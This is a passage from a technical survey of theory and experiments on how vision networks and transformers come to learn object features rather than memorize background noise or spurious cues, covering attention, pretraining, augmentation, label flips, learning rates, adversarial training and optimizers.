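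The most serious reservation is about the initial model, which Li and colleagues assume already maps the different patterns to nearly orthogonal value, key and query vectors, with the query of each voting pattern nearly matching its own key. If this held exactly, an object patch in a picture with 30% object patches would give 54% of its attention to object patches before training begins. The assumption therefore skips most of the hard part of the theory of Jiang and colleagues, which is to show how values and attention come to favour the object from random weights. The assumption is reasonable for fine-tuning, in which a pretrained network learns a new task. Even then, the initial error subtracts from $\alpha$ in the bound, so smaller objects require a better starting model.

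Other proofs also support the claim that attention helps when few patches are informative. *High-Dimensional Analysis of Single-Layer Attention for Sparse-Token Classification* (2025) proves that on long sequences an attention-based classifier can generalize perfectly from much weaker signals than a linear classifier can. After two gradient steps, its attention already starts to focus on the patches that contain the signal. *Attention layers provably solve single-location regression* (Marion, Biau and colleagues, 2024) studies a task in which a single token determines the output and its position changes from example to example. It proves that a simplified attention layer learns to find that token.

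### Learning which patches belong together

In all these models, each object patch on its own is good evidence for the label. But in photographs, a patch of brown fur may belong to a cow or to a rug, and only the patches around it distinguish the two. In *Vision Transformers provably learn spatial structure*, Jelassi, Sander and Li (2022) built a model in which the same feature occurs in the object and in the background, so the network has to use the arrangement of the patches.

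Every picture has its patches divided into the same groups of $C$ positions. In each picture, one randomly chosen group is the object. All its patches contain the same vector $y\,w^*$, where $y=\pm1$ is the label, plus noise. Most background patches contain only noise, but some also contain $w^*$ or $-w^*$, with the sign chosen at random for each patch. These patches outnumber the object patches.

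Suppose a picture has 1,000 patches in 250 groups of four, and a tenth of the background patches contain the feature. The best a linear model can do is add up the feature over the whole picture, because the object may be in any group. The object contributes 4 or −4 to this total, and about 100 background patches contribute a random sum, typically about 10 in size, so the total has the wrong sign in about a third of pictures. Jelassi and colleagues prove that every generalized linear model, which passes a weighted sum of the patches through a single function, misclassifies at least an eighth of pictures.

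Adding up within each group and then cubing each sum works much better. The object's group contributes $4^3=64$. Most background groups contribute 0 or ±1, and a few contribute ±8 or more, so their total is random, with a typical size of about 25. The error falls to about 1%.

In the simplified transformer used in the proof, attention weights depend only on the positions of the patches, not their content, so they are the same for every image. For each position, the network uses these weights to compute a weighted sum of the patches, takes the inner product of that sum with a value vector, and raises the result to an odd power of at least 3.

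Gradient descent trains the attention table and the value vector together, in three phases. At first only the value vector changes much, and it grows along $w^*$. The network now responds to the feature but sums it over the whole picture, like the linear model, so its error remains high. The attention table then begins to change. Combining two patches from the same group strengthens the response whenever that group is the object, and always in the direction of the correct label. Combining patches from different groups usually mixes an object patch with noise or with a feature of random sign. The table entries for pairs within a group therefore grow much faster than those for pairs from different groups. Once they are clearly larger, the value vector grows again and the loss falls to nearly zero.

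Jelassi and colleagues call the result patch association, meaning that the $C$ positions each patch attends to most are exactly the members of its own group. They first prove it for training on the full distribution of pictures, with the value vector already pointing along $w^*$, and then extend it to a finite training set and random starting weights. They also prove that a transformer can classify these pictures almost perfectly without learning any of the groups, so patch association depends on the path gradient descent takes, not on low error alone. In Schaffer and colleagues' toy transformer, low error also did not determine where the patch scores ended up.

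In this proof, each patch attends to its own group, whether it belongs to the object or the background, so the network doesn't learn to attend to the object. The object's signal dominates only because its patches are consistent with each other, and the power activation amplifies that consistency. The network acts much like a convolutional filter with a large window, except that it learns the window's shape.

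Patch association also makes it easier to learn a new task. If the groups stay the same but the feature changes, a network can keep its attention table and retrain only the value vector. The number of pictures it needs then grows with a power of the logarithm of the number of patches. Any method without knowledge of the groups needs a number of pictures that grows with a power of the number of patches itself.

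In a test on real images, Jelassi and colleagues cut CIFAR-100 images into blocks and rearranged the blocks in the same way in every image. When the blocks were small, the accuracy of two convolutional networks, ResNet-18 and VGG-19, dropped sharply, while a vision transformer's accuracy did not change. After training, the similarities between the transformer's position vectors looked scattered, but when the researchers undid the rearrangement, nearby patches had similar vectors. The transformer had therefore learned which positions belong together without any built-in preference for neighbours.

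A small vision transformer whose attention weights depend only on patch position reached 68.9% accuracy on ImageNet, against 71.9% for the standard version. This small gap is surprising if one thinks of attention mainly as a way to find the object, because these weights cannot depend on where the object is. The result concerns only one small network, though, and its later layers can still respond to content that earlier layers have combined.

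Patch association can also fail. When Jelassi and colleagues filled every patch with independent random numbers and used a small convolutional network to define the labels, a one-layer transformer classified new examples well but did not learn the groups that determined the labels. Patch association seems to require pictures in which the patches of a group resemble each other, and it is still unclear when it occurs.

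### Attention learned without labels

A fixed table of positions also fails when the groups of patches change from picture to picture. The top left corner may show sky in a landscape and a wall in an interior, so no single table can describe which patches belong together in both. Huang, Wen and colleagues (2024) make this objection in *A Theoretical Analysis of Self-Supervised Learning for Vision Transformers*. In their model, attention scores combine the position of the patch that attends with the content of the patches it attends to, so the top left patch can learn to look for the sky feature in landscapes and the wall feature in interiors.

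Some proofs concern pretraining without labels, where no class indicates what matters in a picture. In masked pretraining, the network receives a picture with some patches hidden and learns to reconstruct them. In contrastive pretraining, it receives two altered copies of each picture and learns to give the copies similar representations and different pictures dissimilar ones.

Each picture in the model belongs to one of several types, and each type divides the picture into areas differently. The patches in an area all share a feature. One area, called global, is much larger than the others, which are called local. The network is a single attention layer that starts with equal attention on every patch. Its value weights are fixed, so only the attention can change during training.

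For masked pretraining, Huang and colleagues prove that after training, a hidden patch gives nearly all its attention to the visible patches in its own area, whether that area is global or local. This happens because the network reconstructs a hidden patch as a weighted average of visible ones, and only patches from the same area have the right feature.

A hidden patch in a small area may first have to learn to ignore the global area. At the start, the global area gets the most attention because it has the most patches. In a picture of 196 patches, it might have 68 and the local area 8, or shares of 0.35 and 0.04. The gradient that reduces attention on the global area is roughly proportional to the square of its share, 0.12, and the gradient that raises attention on the patch's own area is roughly proportional to that area's share, 0.04. (Both estimates leave out a constant factor for hidden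 patches.) Because the first gradient is larger, the hidden patch stops attending to the global area before it begins to attend to its own. If the two areas are closer in size, it skips the first phase.

Contrastive pretraining instead leads every patch, wherever it is, to attend to the global area, even when that area is only moderately larger than the others. Two copies of a picture become similar if the patches in both attend to the same feature, regardless of which patches do so. The global area starts with the largest share of attention and so gets the largest gradients. Once the network has learned the global area's feature, the loss is close to its minimum, and learning the other features would barely reduce it.

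Huang and colleagues describe global features as things like an animal's shape or fur colour, and local features as details such as leaves in the background. But in their mathematics, the global area is just the largest one. Their theorem therefore implies that contrastive pretraining would direct attention to a cow that fills most of the picture, but to the grass if the cow is small and stands in a large meadow.

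An experiment compared the theory with four versions of the Base vision transformer with 16-pixel patches, trained by masked pretraining, contrastive pretraining, another label-free method called DINO, and training with labels. For each patch in 152 pictures, it recorded the positions of the ten patches that got the most of its attention in the last layer, and measured how much these positions differed from one patch to another. They differed most after masked pretraining, while patches in the other three networks attended to more similar places. This agrees with the theorems on the contrast between masked and contrastive pretraining. However, the measure doesn't show whether a patch attends to its own area, or whether the places that patches share in the other networks are on the object.

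## Changes to the training procedure that favour object features

In the proofs so far, whether a classifier learns the object or the background depends mostly on the data: how many pictures there are, how faint the object is, and how reliably grass appears with cows. The training procedure also matters. A gradient step on a filter is a sum of terms, each the product of a step size, a loss factor, a label and a patch. Data augmentation and adversarial training change the patches, random label flips change the sign of the label, and large learning rates change the step size and, through it, the loss factors. The Muon optimizer rescales the sum.

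### Augmentation and rare views of an object

Data augmentation means training on altered copies of the pictures, for example mirrored or slightly shifted ones. People usually credit its success to the extra data, or to the network learning to ignore the alteration. Shen, Bubeck and Gunasekar (2022), in *Data Augmentation as Feature Manipulation*, argue that it also changes which features gradient descent learns first. If most cows in the training photographs face right, a network may learn to recognize right-facing cows and memorize the few pictures of left-facing ones. Mirroring makes the two views equally common.

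In their model, each picture has one patch with one of $K$ object views, all of length 1, and one patch of strong random noise of length $\sigma_\xi$. View $k$ occurs in a share $\rho_k$ of the $n$ pictures. The activation behaves like a power $q\ge 3$ for small responses, so the race between signal and noise runs as in the two-patch model, except that only the pictures containing a view push the filters toward it. Up to constants, the network learns view $k$ before it memorizes the noise if

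$$n\rho_k > \sigma_\xi^{\,q}.$$

If the noise patch is ten times as long as the object patch and $q=3$, a view has to occur in about 1,000 pictures for the network to learn it. When one view occurs in 1,600 of 2,000 pictures and two others occur in 200 each, the network learns the common view and memorizes the noise in the other 400 pictures. Augmentation in the model adds copies that turn each view into each of the others, which gives 6,000 pictures with 2,000 for every view, so all three views are above the threshold. The copies don't make the noise easier to memorize, because the transformations shuffle the entries of the noise vector, and a shuffled random vector is nearly orthogonal to the original.

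Shen and colleagues prove that without augmentation, gradient descent fits the whole training set before it learns any of the rare views. They also prove that with augmentation, it learns all $K$ views, and the test error shrinks toward zero as the patch dimension grows. Both theorems cover training only until the network first fits its training set, so they don't rule out that it would learn the rare views with longer training. Both also assume that augmentation turns one view exactly into another. Mirroring does this for left-facing and right-facing cows, but no standard augmentation turns a wheel into a headlight.

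A linear classifier needs this help much less. By the estimate of Shen and colleagues, a simple linear rule that averages the training patches learns a view once its share exceeds about $\sigma_\xi^2/\sqrt{nd}$. In the example above, with patches of a million entries, that is 0.2% of the pictures, against 50% for the network. (Linear rules have a different weakness, since they fail when background patches contain faint traces of the wrong class.)

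Their experiments also cover predictive background, which the theorems leave out. They added a row of random pixel values to some of the cat and dog pictures from CIFAR-10, for example at row 9 for cats and row 22 for dogs. In one version of the training set, they randomly moved this row up or down by at most two pixels in every epoch and left the rest of the picture unchanged. This improved accuracy on test pictures without the row. The row still lay in the upper half for cats and the lower half for dogs, so it was as predictive as before, but it was harder to learn. Random cropping, which also shifts the animal, sometimes improved accuracy more. Training on pictures with exchanged backgrounds would directly reduce the correlation between background and label.

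Two other experiments tested how much extra training pictures help. With 25,000 CIFAR-10 pictures, adding one fixed altered copy of each raised accuracy almost as much as adding 25,000 new pictures. On artificial data in which the view was the position of a coloured pixel, extra examples of the most common position did not help a small convolutional network at moderate noise levels, and sometimes lowered its accuracy on a balanced test set.

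### Cutting patches out and pasting them in

Cutout blanks a random rectangle of each training picture. CutMix fills the rectangle with the same region of another training picture and mixes the two labels in proportion to area, so a picture that is three quarters dog and one quarter cat is labelled 75% dog and 25% cat. *Provable Benefit of Cutout and CutMix for Feature Learning* (Oh and Yun, 2024) compares both with ordinary training on pictures of at least eight patches. One patch has an object feature of length 1, one has strong noise, and the rest have weaker noise. The network has a single filter per class and an activation whose slope is never zero.

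With this activation, the network's early learning speed depends on the number of pictures containing a feature, for features, and on the squared length of a noise patch, for noise. Oh and Yun choose the feature frequencies so that the network learns common features fastest, followed by strong noise, rare features, weak noise and extremely rare features.

Ordinary training ends much as in the multi-view model: the network learns the common features and memorizes the strong noise in the pictures that lack them. If Cutout blanks two patches out of eight, about 21% of the altered copies of a picture lose the strong noise and keep the object. Memorized strong noise doesn't help the network classify these copies, so they continue to train it to respond to the object. However, Cutout can't blank all the weak noise at once, and the network memorizes that noise before it learns the extremely rare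 features.

| | Ordinary training | Cutout | CutMix |
|---|---|---|---|
| Noise that a feature has to outpace | Strong | Weak | None |
| Test accuracy implied by the theorems if features occur in 80%, 15% and 5% of pictures | 90% | 97.5% | Nearly 100% |
| Features learned in a simulation with these frequencies | Common | Common and rare | All three |
| Test accuracy of a ResNet-18 on CIFAR-10 | 95.16% | 96.05% | 96.29% |

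The theoretical accuracies follow from the network guessing at random on pictures whose feature it hasn't learned. For ordinary training and Cutout, the theorems hold for a very long time after the network fits its training set, which closes the gap that Shen and colleagues had left. Even the "extremely rare" features have to occur in far more than $\sqrt n$ of the $n$ pictures, so the theorems don't cover a feature that appears in only a handful of them.

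The simulation used 300 pictures with three patches each. The common feature of a class occurs in 120 of them on average, and the squared length of the strong noise is 125. The simulation therefore lacked the large gaps that the proof assumes, but the predicted pattern still appeared.

CutMix works differently, by penalising a network that relies on one dominant patch. For a picture made of four cat patches and four dog patches, labelled half cat and half dog, the best output is zero, meaning undecided. If the network recognises each picture by one dominant patch, its output on the mixture depends on which dominant patches survived the cut, and it is often confidently wrong. If every patch contributes equally, the cat and dog contributions cancel in every such mixture. Oh and Yun prove that at the minimum of the CutMix loss every patch of a class's training pictures contributes exactly the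 same amount, whatever its frequency or strength, and that gradient descent gets close to this minimum. In the simulation, the response to the common feature rose and then fell as training approached the minimum.

CutMix favours object features only in the sense that the network learns all of them. The network also memorizes the background noise just as thoroughly, but it still classifies new pictures correctly because it hardly responds to their unfamiliar backgrounds. Oh and Yun acknowledge that memorizing noise could hurt performance on photographs. If the background were grass instead of noise, the network would presumably give cow and grass equal weight.

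One experiment on photographs compared ResNet-18 networks trained on a tenth of CIFAR-10 with ordinary training, Cutout or CutMix, and examined which of the remaining pictures each network got wrong. The C-score, a published measure of how regular each training picture is, is lower for harder pictures. The misclassified pictures had an average C-score of 0.687 with ordinary training, 0.679 with Cutout and 0.670 with CutMix. Pictures that only the networks trained with Cutout or CutMix got right included frogs of unusual colours. The differences are in the predicted order but small, and a low C-score is only a rough indicator that a picture contains a rare feature.

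### Flipping labels at random

Han and colleagues showed that when some labels are wrong throughout training, a network eventually memorizes the backgrounds of the mislabelled pictures. Randomly flipping labels anew at each step has nearly the opposite effect. Huang, Han and colleagues (2025) study this method in *How Does Label Noise Gradient Descent Improve Generalization*, using the two-patch model with a squared ReLU. At each step, they reverse each picture's label with probability $p$, independently of earlier steps.

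Let $z$ be the network's output in favour of a picture's true label. With probability $1-p$, the picture pushes the filters toward its label with force $1/(1+e^{z})$, which is tiny once $z$ is large. With probability $p$, it pushes the other way with force $1/(1+e^{-z})$, which is then close to 1. The average push is

$$\frac{1-p}{1+e^{z}} - \frac{p}{1+e^{-z}} = \frac{1}{1+e^{z}} - p ,$$

which vanishes at $z=\log\frac{1-p}{p}$, or about 2.2 for $p=0.1$. Memorizing a background further than this costs more on the flipped steps than it gains on the others. The noise coefficients stop growing and fluctuate around a constant, while the loss stays well above zero, so the pictures go on pushing the filters long after an ordinary run would have gone quiet.

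All the pictures contribute to the updates of the object's coefficient, so the individual flips mostly cancel. In the proof, the coefficient keeps growing exponentially until it is large enough to determine how new pictures are classified. This step is delicate because the balance that limits the noise also weakens the average update to the object's coefficient.

When the SNR is below roughly $1/\sqrt n$, ordinary gradient descent provably brings the training loss as low as desired but has a test error of at least 0.24. With label flips, the training loss provably stays at a constant level and the test error is at most $2\exp(-Cd/n^2)$ for a constant $C$. In a comparison by Huang and colleagues, reaching low test error with flips takes about $1/(n\cdot\text{SNR}^2)$ times as long as fitting the training set without them. Sharpness-aware minimization also limits noise memorization early in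 training, but the proof applies only when the object vector has at least a certain length, and each step requires two gradient computations.

In a simulation with 200 pictures and a 10% flip rate, the training loss stayed around 0.5 while test accuracy rose steadily. Ordinary gradient descent reached a loss near zero but did poorly on new pictures. In this simulation $n\cdot\text{SNR}^2 = 1.6$, which is at the edge of the low-SNR range. A broader set of runs, with 100 to 700 pictures and an SNR from 0.03 to 0.10, is more convincing. In those runs, the flips gave perfect test accuracy over a wider range of settings than ordinary gradient descent did.

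The closest test on real pictures used handwritten zeros and ones from MNIST, with strong random noise added around the border. Training on 100 of these pictures with a 15% flip rate gave higher test accuracy than ordinary training. VGG-16 also did better with flips on 1,000 CIFAR-10 pictures, and the improvement grew as the researchers added more noise. That noise covered the object as well as the background, so the result supports the claim about low SNR more than one about background patches.

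### Large learning rates

The learning rate is the step size $\eta$. If it is large, the output overshoots its target and bounces, and the bouncing can help a faint feature to grow. Suppose every picture has a strong feature, say grass, and a faint one, the cow. The activation is a square, the target output is 1, and the loss is half the squared error. While the cow's contribution is negligible, the output is $f=r^2$, where $r$ is the filter's response to the grass, and each step gives

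$$r \leftarrow r\,\big(1+a(1-f)\big),$$

with $a$ equal to $2\eta$ times the squared length of the grass vector. For $a$ below 1, the output settles at 1 and the push disappears, with the cow still unlearned.

For $a$ slightly above 1, the output swings around the target without settling. If $r$ neither dies out nor explodes, $\log(1+a(1-f))$ must average zero over a cycle. Since $\log(1+x) < x$ for every nonzero $x$, the average of $1-f$ must be positive. With $a=1.2$, for example, the output alternates between 0.53 and 1.30, falling short of the target by 0.083 on average. This average shortfall also strengthens the response to the cow. If the cow's vector has a tenth of the grass's squared length, the response to it grows by 1.8% every two steps and doubles in about 78 steps.

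The leftover push also acts on noise patches, but each noise patch receives it only from its own image, so the usual comparison between signal and noise still applies. The argument depends on a loss with a fixed target, which cross-entropy lacks unless something like random label flips creates one. In that case, the fluctuations probably help the object in a similar way.

When a network is trained with cross-entropy and the background usually predicts the label, large learning rates act mainly through the exceptions, images whose background is misleading, such as cows on a beach. In *Large Learning Rates Simultaneously Achieve Robustness to Spurious Correlations and Compressibility*, Barsbey, Prieto and colleagues (2025) observe that networks learn the shortcut, here the background, first at any learning rate. A large learning rate then makes the weights and outputs grow fast, so the network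 soon makes confident predictions that are right on the majority and wrong on the exceptions. By their proposition, if a network follows the shortcut and its outputs grow by a factor $k$, the loss on the exceptions relative to the loss on the majority grows like $k e^{\alpha k}$ for some positive $\alpha$.

If 2.5% of the pictures are exceptions, they contribute 2.5% of the total gradient magnitude at the start of training. They contribute 6.5% at a margin of 1, half at 3.7, and about 79% at 5. In the calculation by LaBonte and Muthukumar, the shortcut stops growing at a margin of 3.7 because the gradients from the two groups balance. A network trained with small steps approaches that margin gradually and has time to memorize the exceptions. Large steps carry the network past it, and the exceptions' gradient then acts strongly against the shortcut.

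Barsbey and colleagues tested the effect of the learning rate on several datasets with a built-in shortcut, such as coloured digits and pairs of digits in which the brighter one was misleading. The shortcut failed in between 2.5% and 10% of the training pictures. Higher learning rates gave fully connected networks, convolutional networks and ResNets higher accuracy on test sets where the shortcut was useless. A transformer pretrained on ImageNet improved in the same way on photographs of faces and on Waterbirds. The gains lasted only up to the learning rate at which training broke down. Raising the learning rate worked at least as well as adjusting the batch size, momentum or weight penalties, using a loss that emphasises hard examples, or using a form of sharpness-aware minimization.

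The evidence for the mechanism is correlational. In ResNet-18 runs, the peak share of the loss from exceptions during training closely tracked the final accuracy without the shortcut, but something else that comes with large steps could cause both.

The evidence that this also happens with ordinary photographs is weaker. In tests on CIFAR-10 and CIFAR-100, a segmentation program separated object from background, and an attribution method scored how much each pixel contributed to the prediction. At higher learning rates, a smaller share of the score fell on the background. In the example pictures, low-rate networks respond to background, colour or texture, and high-rate networks to outlines. But the pictures were chosen from those that high-rate networks were more likely to classify correctly, which makes this contrast more likely to appear.

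If every cow in the training set stands on grass, there are no exceptions for large steps to amplify.

### Adversarial training of transformers

Adversarial training trains a network to withstand small changes to an image that an attacker makes to cause an error. At each step, an inner search finds the most damaging change to each patch, up to a length $\tau$, and gradient descent then uses the altered patches. *Benign Overfitting in Adversarial Training for Vision Transformers* analyses this procedure in the attention model of Jiang and colleagues, where one of the $M$ patches is an object patch of length $\|\mu\|$, and finds that the outcome depends on $\tau$.

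For $\tau$ up to about $\|\mu\|/\log d_h$, where $d_h$ is the length of the queries and keys, training resembles ordinary training, with the same feedback between values and attention and the same requirement that $N\cdot\text{SNR}^2$ exceed a constant. When $\tau$ is larger but still below the order of $\|\mu\|$, the changes cancel the difference between the updates for object and noise, and every attention weight stays near $1/M$. The network can still classify correctly, because the value weights learn the object on their own, as in a linear model. This takes $M$ times as long and requires $N\cdot\text{SNR}^2$ to exceed about $1/\epsilon$, where $\epsilon$ is the target training loss. Once $\tau$ reaches $\|\mu\|$, every classifier has an error of at least 25% on attacked pictures. A change of $0.71\,\|\mu\|$ is already enough to erase the distinction between the two classes, because it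 can move either class's object vector to the midpoint between them.

An experiment with 25 pictures of two patches each tracked the entropy of the attention weights, which is zero when one patch gets all the attention and highest when both patches share it equally.

| $\tau$ as a fraction of the object's length | Attention | Training loss |
|---|---|---|
| 0.02 | Concentrates on one patch | Falls to zero fastest |
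| 0.1 | Stays nearly uniform | Falls to zero more slowly |
| 0.5 | | Does not fall |

The value weights grew most at 0.1, as expected if they must classify the images without help from attention. At 0.02, attention probably concentrates on the object patch, since the SNR was 16, but entropy alone cannot confirm this. The formula $\|\mu\|/\log d_h$ gives 0.16 for this network, which is the right scale for the boundary but not its exact location. The theory does not explain the failure at 0.5, which falls outside the theorem about attacks longer than the object itself.

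With small perturbations, attention can still focus on the object, but these results don't indicate that it does so better than with ordinary training. With medium-sized perturbations, the network is accurate and relies on the object, even though its attention is nearly uniform, with about half on each of the two patches. A cluttered photograph would be a harder case.

### Muon against Adam and SGD

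Optimizers also differ in how they turn the gradient into a step. SGD moves furthest in the directions where the gradient is largest. Muon splits the gradient of a weight matrix into separate directions, each with a strength called a singular value, and sets all the strengths to 1, so it steps as far in weak directions as in strong ones.

*To Use or not to Use Muon* (Dragutinović, Zhang and Ranganath, 2026) begins with two-layer linear networks, where the dynamics can be solved. Gradient descent learns the directions one after another, strongest first, taking time proportional to $1/s$ for a direction of strength $s$. A simplified Muon learns them all at the same speed, so it finishes the weak ones first, in time proportional to $\sqrt s$. With strengths of 4 and 1, the weak direction takes four times as long as the strong one under gradient descent, but half as long under simplified Muon.

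Earlier studies had concluded that the one-at-a-time order makes SGD rely more on shortcuts than Muon or Adam, an older default optimizer that scales each weight's step separately. Dragutinović and colleagues tested this by adding one bright pixel to MNIST digits, at a position that depended on the digit. During training, both the digit and the pixel predicted the label perfectly. The convolutional network trained with SGD relied on the digit alone for much longer than the one trained with Muon. When the pixel was later placed at the position for a different digit, the final SGD network mostly classified images by the digit, while the final Muon network mostly used the pixel.

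Which optimizer did better depended on the brightness of the pixel. SGD did better when the pixel was faint, because the digit was then the stronger feature and SGD learned it first. When the pixel was bright, SGD learned the pixel first, and Muon did better because it learned the digit alongside the pixel. Neither optimizer resists shortcuts better in general. Dragutinović and colleagues compared the networks when each was most accurate on digits without the pixel, and someone without such images would not know when to stop training.

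Learning at equal speed led to worse generalisation in a second experiment, in which seven kinds of input and seven kinds of output shared one hidden layer. Training covered 14 of the 49 pairings, and a single simple rule solved all 49. The network trained with SGD learned the rule and handled the other 35 pairings, while the one trained with simplified Muon fitted the 14 but did poorly on the rest.

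These results don't use the two-patch model. The linear theory has no patches, and the digit images have no noise background that varies from image to image, so the results apply to predictive cues but not to clutter. In the two-patch model, the object's main advantage over clutter is that its contribution to the gradient recurs across images, which tends to give it a larger singular value. Muon discards differences in singular value, so it might memorize clutter sooner than SGD.

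## Experiments on images with planted backgrounds

To make a planted image, a researcher pastes a real object onto a chosen background, or adds something like a coloured square to a photograph. The researcher knows exactly where the object is and how often the background matches the label. If two training sets differ only in their backgrounds, any difference between the trained networks beyond run-to-run variation comes from the backgrounds. Ordinary photographs, such as Beery and colleagues' wildlife pictures, rarely allow this comparison.

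### A threshold for weak responses

In the two-patch model, background noise does harm because the network memorizes it. Background clutter can also cause errors in a network that has memorized nothing, because a filter for the object responds slightly to every background patch, and these small responses add up over a large image. Karp, Winston and colleagues (2021) prove in *Local Signal Adaptivity* that gradient descent can train a small convolutional network to suppress these responses.

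Each of their pictures has one object patch $yw^\star$, where $w^\star$ has length 1, at an arbitrary position among $k$ patches of Gaussian noise with standard deviation $\sigma = \log k/\sqrt k$. Suppose $k=1000$, so $\sigma$ is about 0.22, and the filter already equals $w^\star$. Its response to the object is 1 or −1, and its response to a noise patch is typically about 0.22 in size. The thousand noise responses add up to a random total, typically about 6.9 in size, so a linear classifier, which sums all the responses, gets the label wrong in about 44% of pictures.

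The network has one filter and one bias $b$, a trainable number that it adds to each response before the activation:

$$\phi_b(z) = \max(0,\, z+b) - \max(0,\, -z+b).$$

If $b$ is negative, this function sets every response smaller than $|b|$ to zero and shrinks the others by $|b|$. With $b=-0.7$, the object patch still contributes 0.3, while only one or two of the thousand noise patches give a nonzero output, usually less than 0.1.

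Training starts from a tiny random filter and $b=0$. The object patch pushes the filter toward $w^\star$ with roughly constant force. The noise patches push back in proportion to the filter's current component along $w^\star$, so the object patch has the stronger effect while that component is small. The object patch also raises the bias $b$, which lets more of its own response through, while the noise patches lower it. At first $b$ rises slightly, but as the filter grows, so do its responses to the noise, and the noise patches begin to have the stronger effect on $b$. Karp and colleagues show that the noise patches keep lowering $b$ for as long as the network misclassifies more than 1% of pictures.

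Each training step in this proof uses new images, so the network cannot memorize backgrounds. The theorem therefore adds to the work on whether networks learn signal faster than they memorize noise, but does not settle that question. The result also depends partly on the architecture, in which both halves of $\phi_b$ share one filter and the output weights are fixed. It is an open question whether a network would learn the same threshold if its output weights were also trained.

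In the kernel regime, the random starting filters determine which patches activate the neurons, and training can't turn those filters toward the object. Karp and colleagues prove that a kernel model with a constant number of random filters has an error of at least 10%, whatever its weights and biases. The proof covers only noise of variance $1/d$, where $d$ is the patch dimension, and doesn't rule out that a much wider kernel model would succeed.

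### Brighter backgrounds for networks and kernels

To test this on images, Karp and colleagues shrank CIFAR-10 photographs to 16×16 pixels and pasted each onto a 32×32 background, which was either a plant photograph from ImageNet or Gaussian noise. In another set, CIFAR-Vehicles, a vehicle occupied one random corner and animals filled the other three. In every set, the background carried no information about the label.

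They raised the background intensity in steps and, at each level, trained a 10-layer WideResNet (a ResNet with many more filters per layer) and its kernel counterpart. For each model, the table gives the accuracy at the highest intensity as a share of the model's zero-noise accuracy.

| Task and background | WideResNet | Kernel |
|---|---|---|
| Ten classes, plant photographs | 98.97% | 69.75% |
| Four kinds of vehicle, animals in the other corners | 97.25% | 76.37% |
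| Animal or vehicle, plant photographs | 99.79% | 92.81% |
| Animal or vehicle, Gaussian noise | 96.83% | 85.54% |

The two-class task gives the fairest comparison because the kernel was nearly as accurate as the network when the background was blank. The kernel's accuracy fell by about 7% with plant backgrounds and 14% with noise, which is less than on the other tasks but still far more than the network's fell.

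The vehicle task is harder to explain by a threshold alone. A picture of a dog has edges and textures as strong as those of a truck, so removing weak responses isn't enough. The filters have to respond to patterns that vehicles have and animals lack. The task makes this easier in one way, because an animal is never the correct answer. A second vehicle in another corner would presumably have been harder to ignore.

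The experiments on MNIST digits address the gap that the theorem leaves. Karp and colleagues placed the digits on larger backgrounds of Gaussian noise and compared a small convolutional network with kernels up to 100 times wider. On 20,000 digits, they also compared it with the infinitely wide kernel. The kernels matched the network without noise but all fell behind with it, so extra width did not make up for fixed features, at least on digits. *Mechanism of feature learning in convolutional neural networks* (2023) found that kernel machines that learn patch features can handle these noisy backgrounds, which also suggests that the other kernels fell behind because their features were fixed.

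The evidence that deep networks use a threshold like the one in the proof is indirect. During training on ordinary CIFAR-10 pictures, the share of active neurons in the WideResNet's intermediate layers fell. A learned threshold would have this effect, but the measurement doesn't show whether neurons stopped responding to the background or to the object.

### Transformers with plants and noise borders

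Li and colleagues used the same method to test their theory of attention on a deeper transformer. They replaced a 26×26-pixel region of each plant photograph with a resized CIFAR-10 picture, so about 66% of the image was relevant to the label. The network had five blocks with four attention heads each and started from weights pretrained on CIFAR-100.

Because they knew where the background was, they could delete its tokens and raise the share of relevant tokens, $\alpha$, from 0.66 toward 1. Test accuracy rose as they deleted more background and as they added training pictures. They also measured how many training pictures the network needed at each $\alpha$, running ten trials per setting and counting a trial as a success at 77.5% test accuracy. According to their bound, this number grows like $1/\alpha^2$, which changes by a factor of only 2.3 between $\alpha = 0.66$ and $\alpha = 1$, too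 little to distinguish this rule sharply from a similar one.

Deleting the plants helped the transformer, so it had not learned to ignore them completely. This seems at odds with the WideResNet, which lost only about 1% of its accuracy when plants covered three quarters of the picture. The difference may come from the architecture, since transformers usually need more training pictures. The comparisons also differ, because a black background still takes up positions in the picture, while a deleted token takes up none and can't draw attention away from the others.

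In a second experiment, the task was to tell birds from airplanes, and the background predicted the label in the 10,000 training pictures. Li and colleagues put plants behind 90% of the birds and 10% of the airplanes, and left the rest on a blank background. In the 2,000 test pictures, half of each class had plants. A classifier that looked only at the background would therefore score 90% on the training pictures, if the classes were equally common, and 50% on the test pictures.

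Deleting background tokens raised test accuracy here too. The gain is consistent with the network using the plants as a cue, but some of it may come from removing clutter, because deleting plants unrelated to the label also helped in the ten-class task. Repeating the test with plants equally common behind birds and airplanes would show how much clutter contributes.

Li and colleagues ran the bird test starting from two pretrained networks. One had been pretrained on CIFAR-100, which has no bird or airplane classes, and the other on 4,000 CIFAR-10 pictures from the eight classes other than birds and airplanes. The network pretrained on CIFAR-100 did better, which fits their theory, since the theory requires a good initial model.

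Jiang and colleagues filled a border four pixels wide around MNIST digits with Gaussian noise, then multiplied the digit and the noise by different factors. They took the signal-to-noise ratio to be 0.2 when the factors were 1/6 for the digit and 5/6 for the noise, and 2.0 when they were 2/3 and 1/3. They trained a transformer with two attention layers, each with four heads, on 3,000 to 8,400 digits.

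The test loss was lower with more training digits and with a higher SNR, and the heatmap shows a transition between benign and harmful overfitting. This pattern appears even though the noisy border covers nearly half of the image, whereas the proof confines the noise to a single patch of strong noise. But the experiment barely tests the rule $N\cdot\text{SNR}^2$ itself. The number of digits varied by a factor of 2.8 and the square of the SNR by a factor of 100, so nearly all the variation in the product came from the SNR. Any theory in which noise raises the test loss and more data lowers it would predict the same pattern.

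### When the easier cue wins

In these tests, the background was either uninformative or less reliable than the object. In *What shapes feature representations?*, Hermann and Lampinen (2020) tested what a network does when two cues predict the label equally well. They made pictures in which each object has one of ten shapes, one of ten textures and one of ten colours, at a random position and angle. In one training set, shape and colour always went together (every triangle might be red, for example), so either was enough to predict the label. In another, shape and texture went together. They trained AlexNet, an early deep convolutional network, and ResNet-50, then froze the weights and trained a linear classifier on the activations to read out each feature.

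Colour was easier to read out from the trained networks than shape, and shape was easier than texture. Untrained networks showed the same order, and a linear classifier could already read colour perfectly from the last convolutional layer of an untrained AlexNet. Training sometimes made the less readable of the two cues harder to read out than before, even though that cue predicted the label perfectly.

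In the proofs, the random starting weights decide which of two equally strong views a network learns, but in these experiments the architecture makes colour easy to read from almost any random start, so the preference for colour varies little between runs. A background with a uniform colour, such as grass, might have a similar advantage over an animal's shape. However, a linear read-out measures the information in the activations, and the network's prediction may not use all of it.

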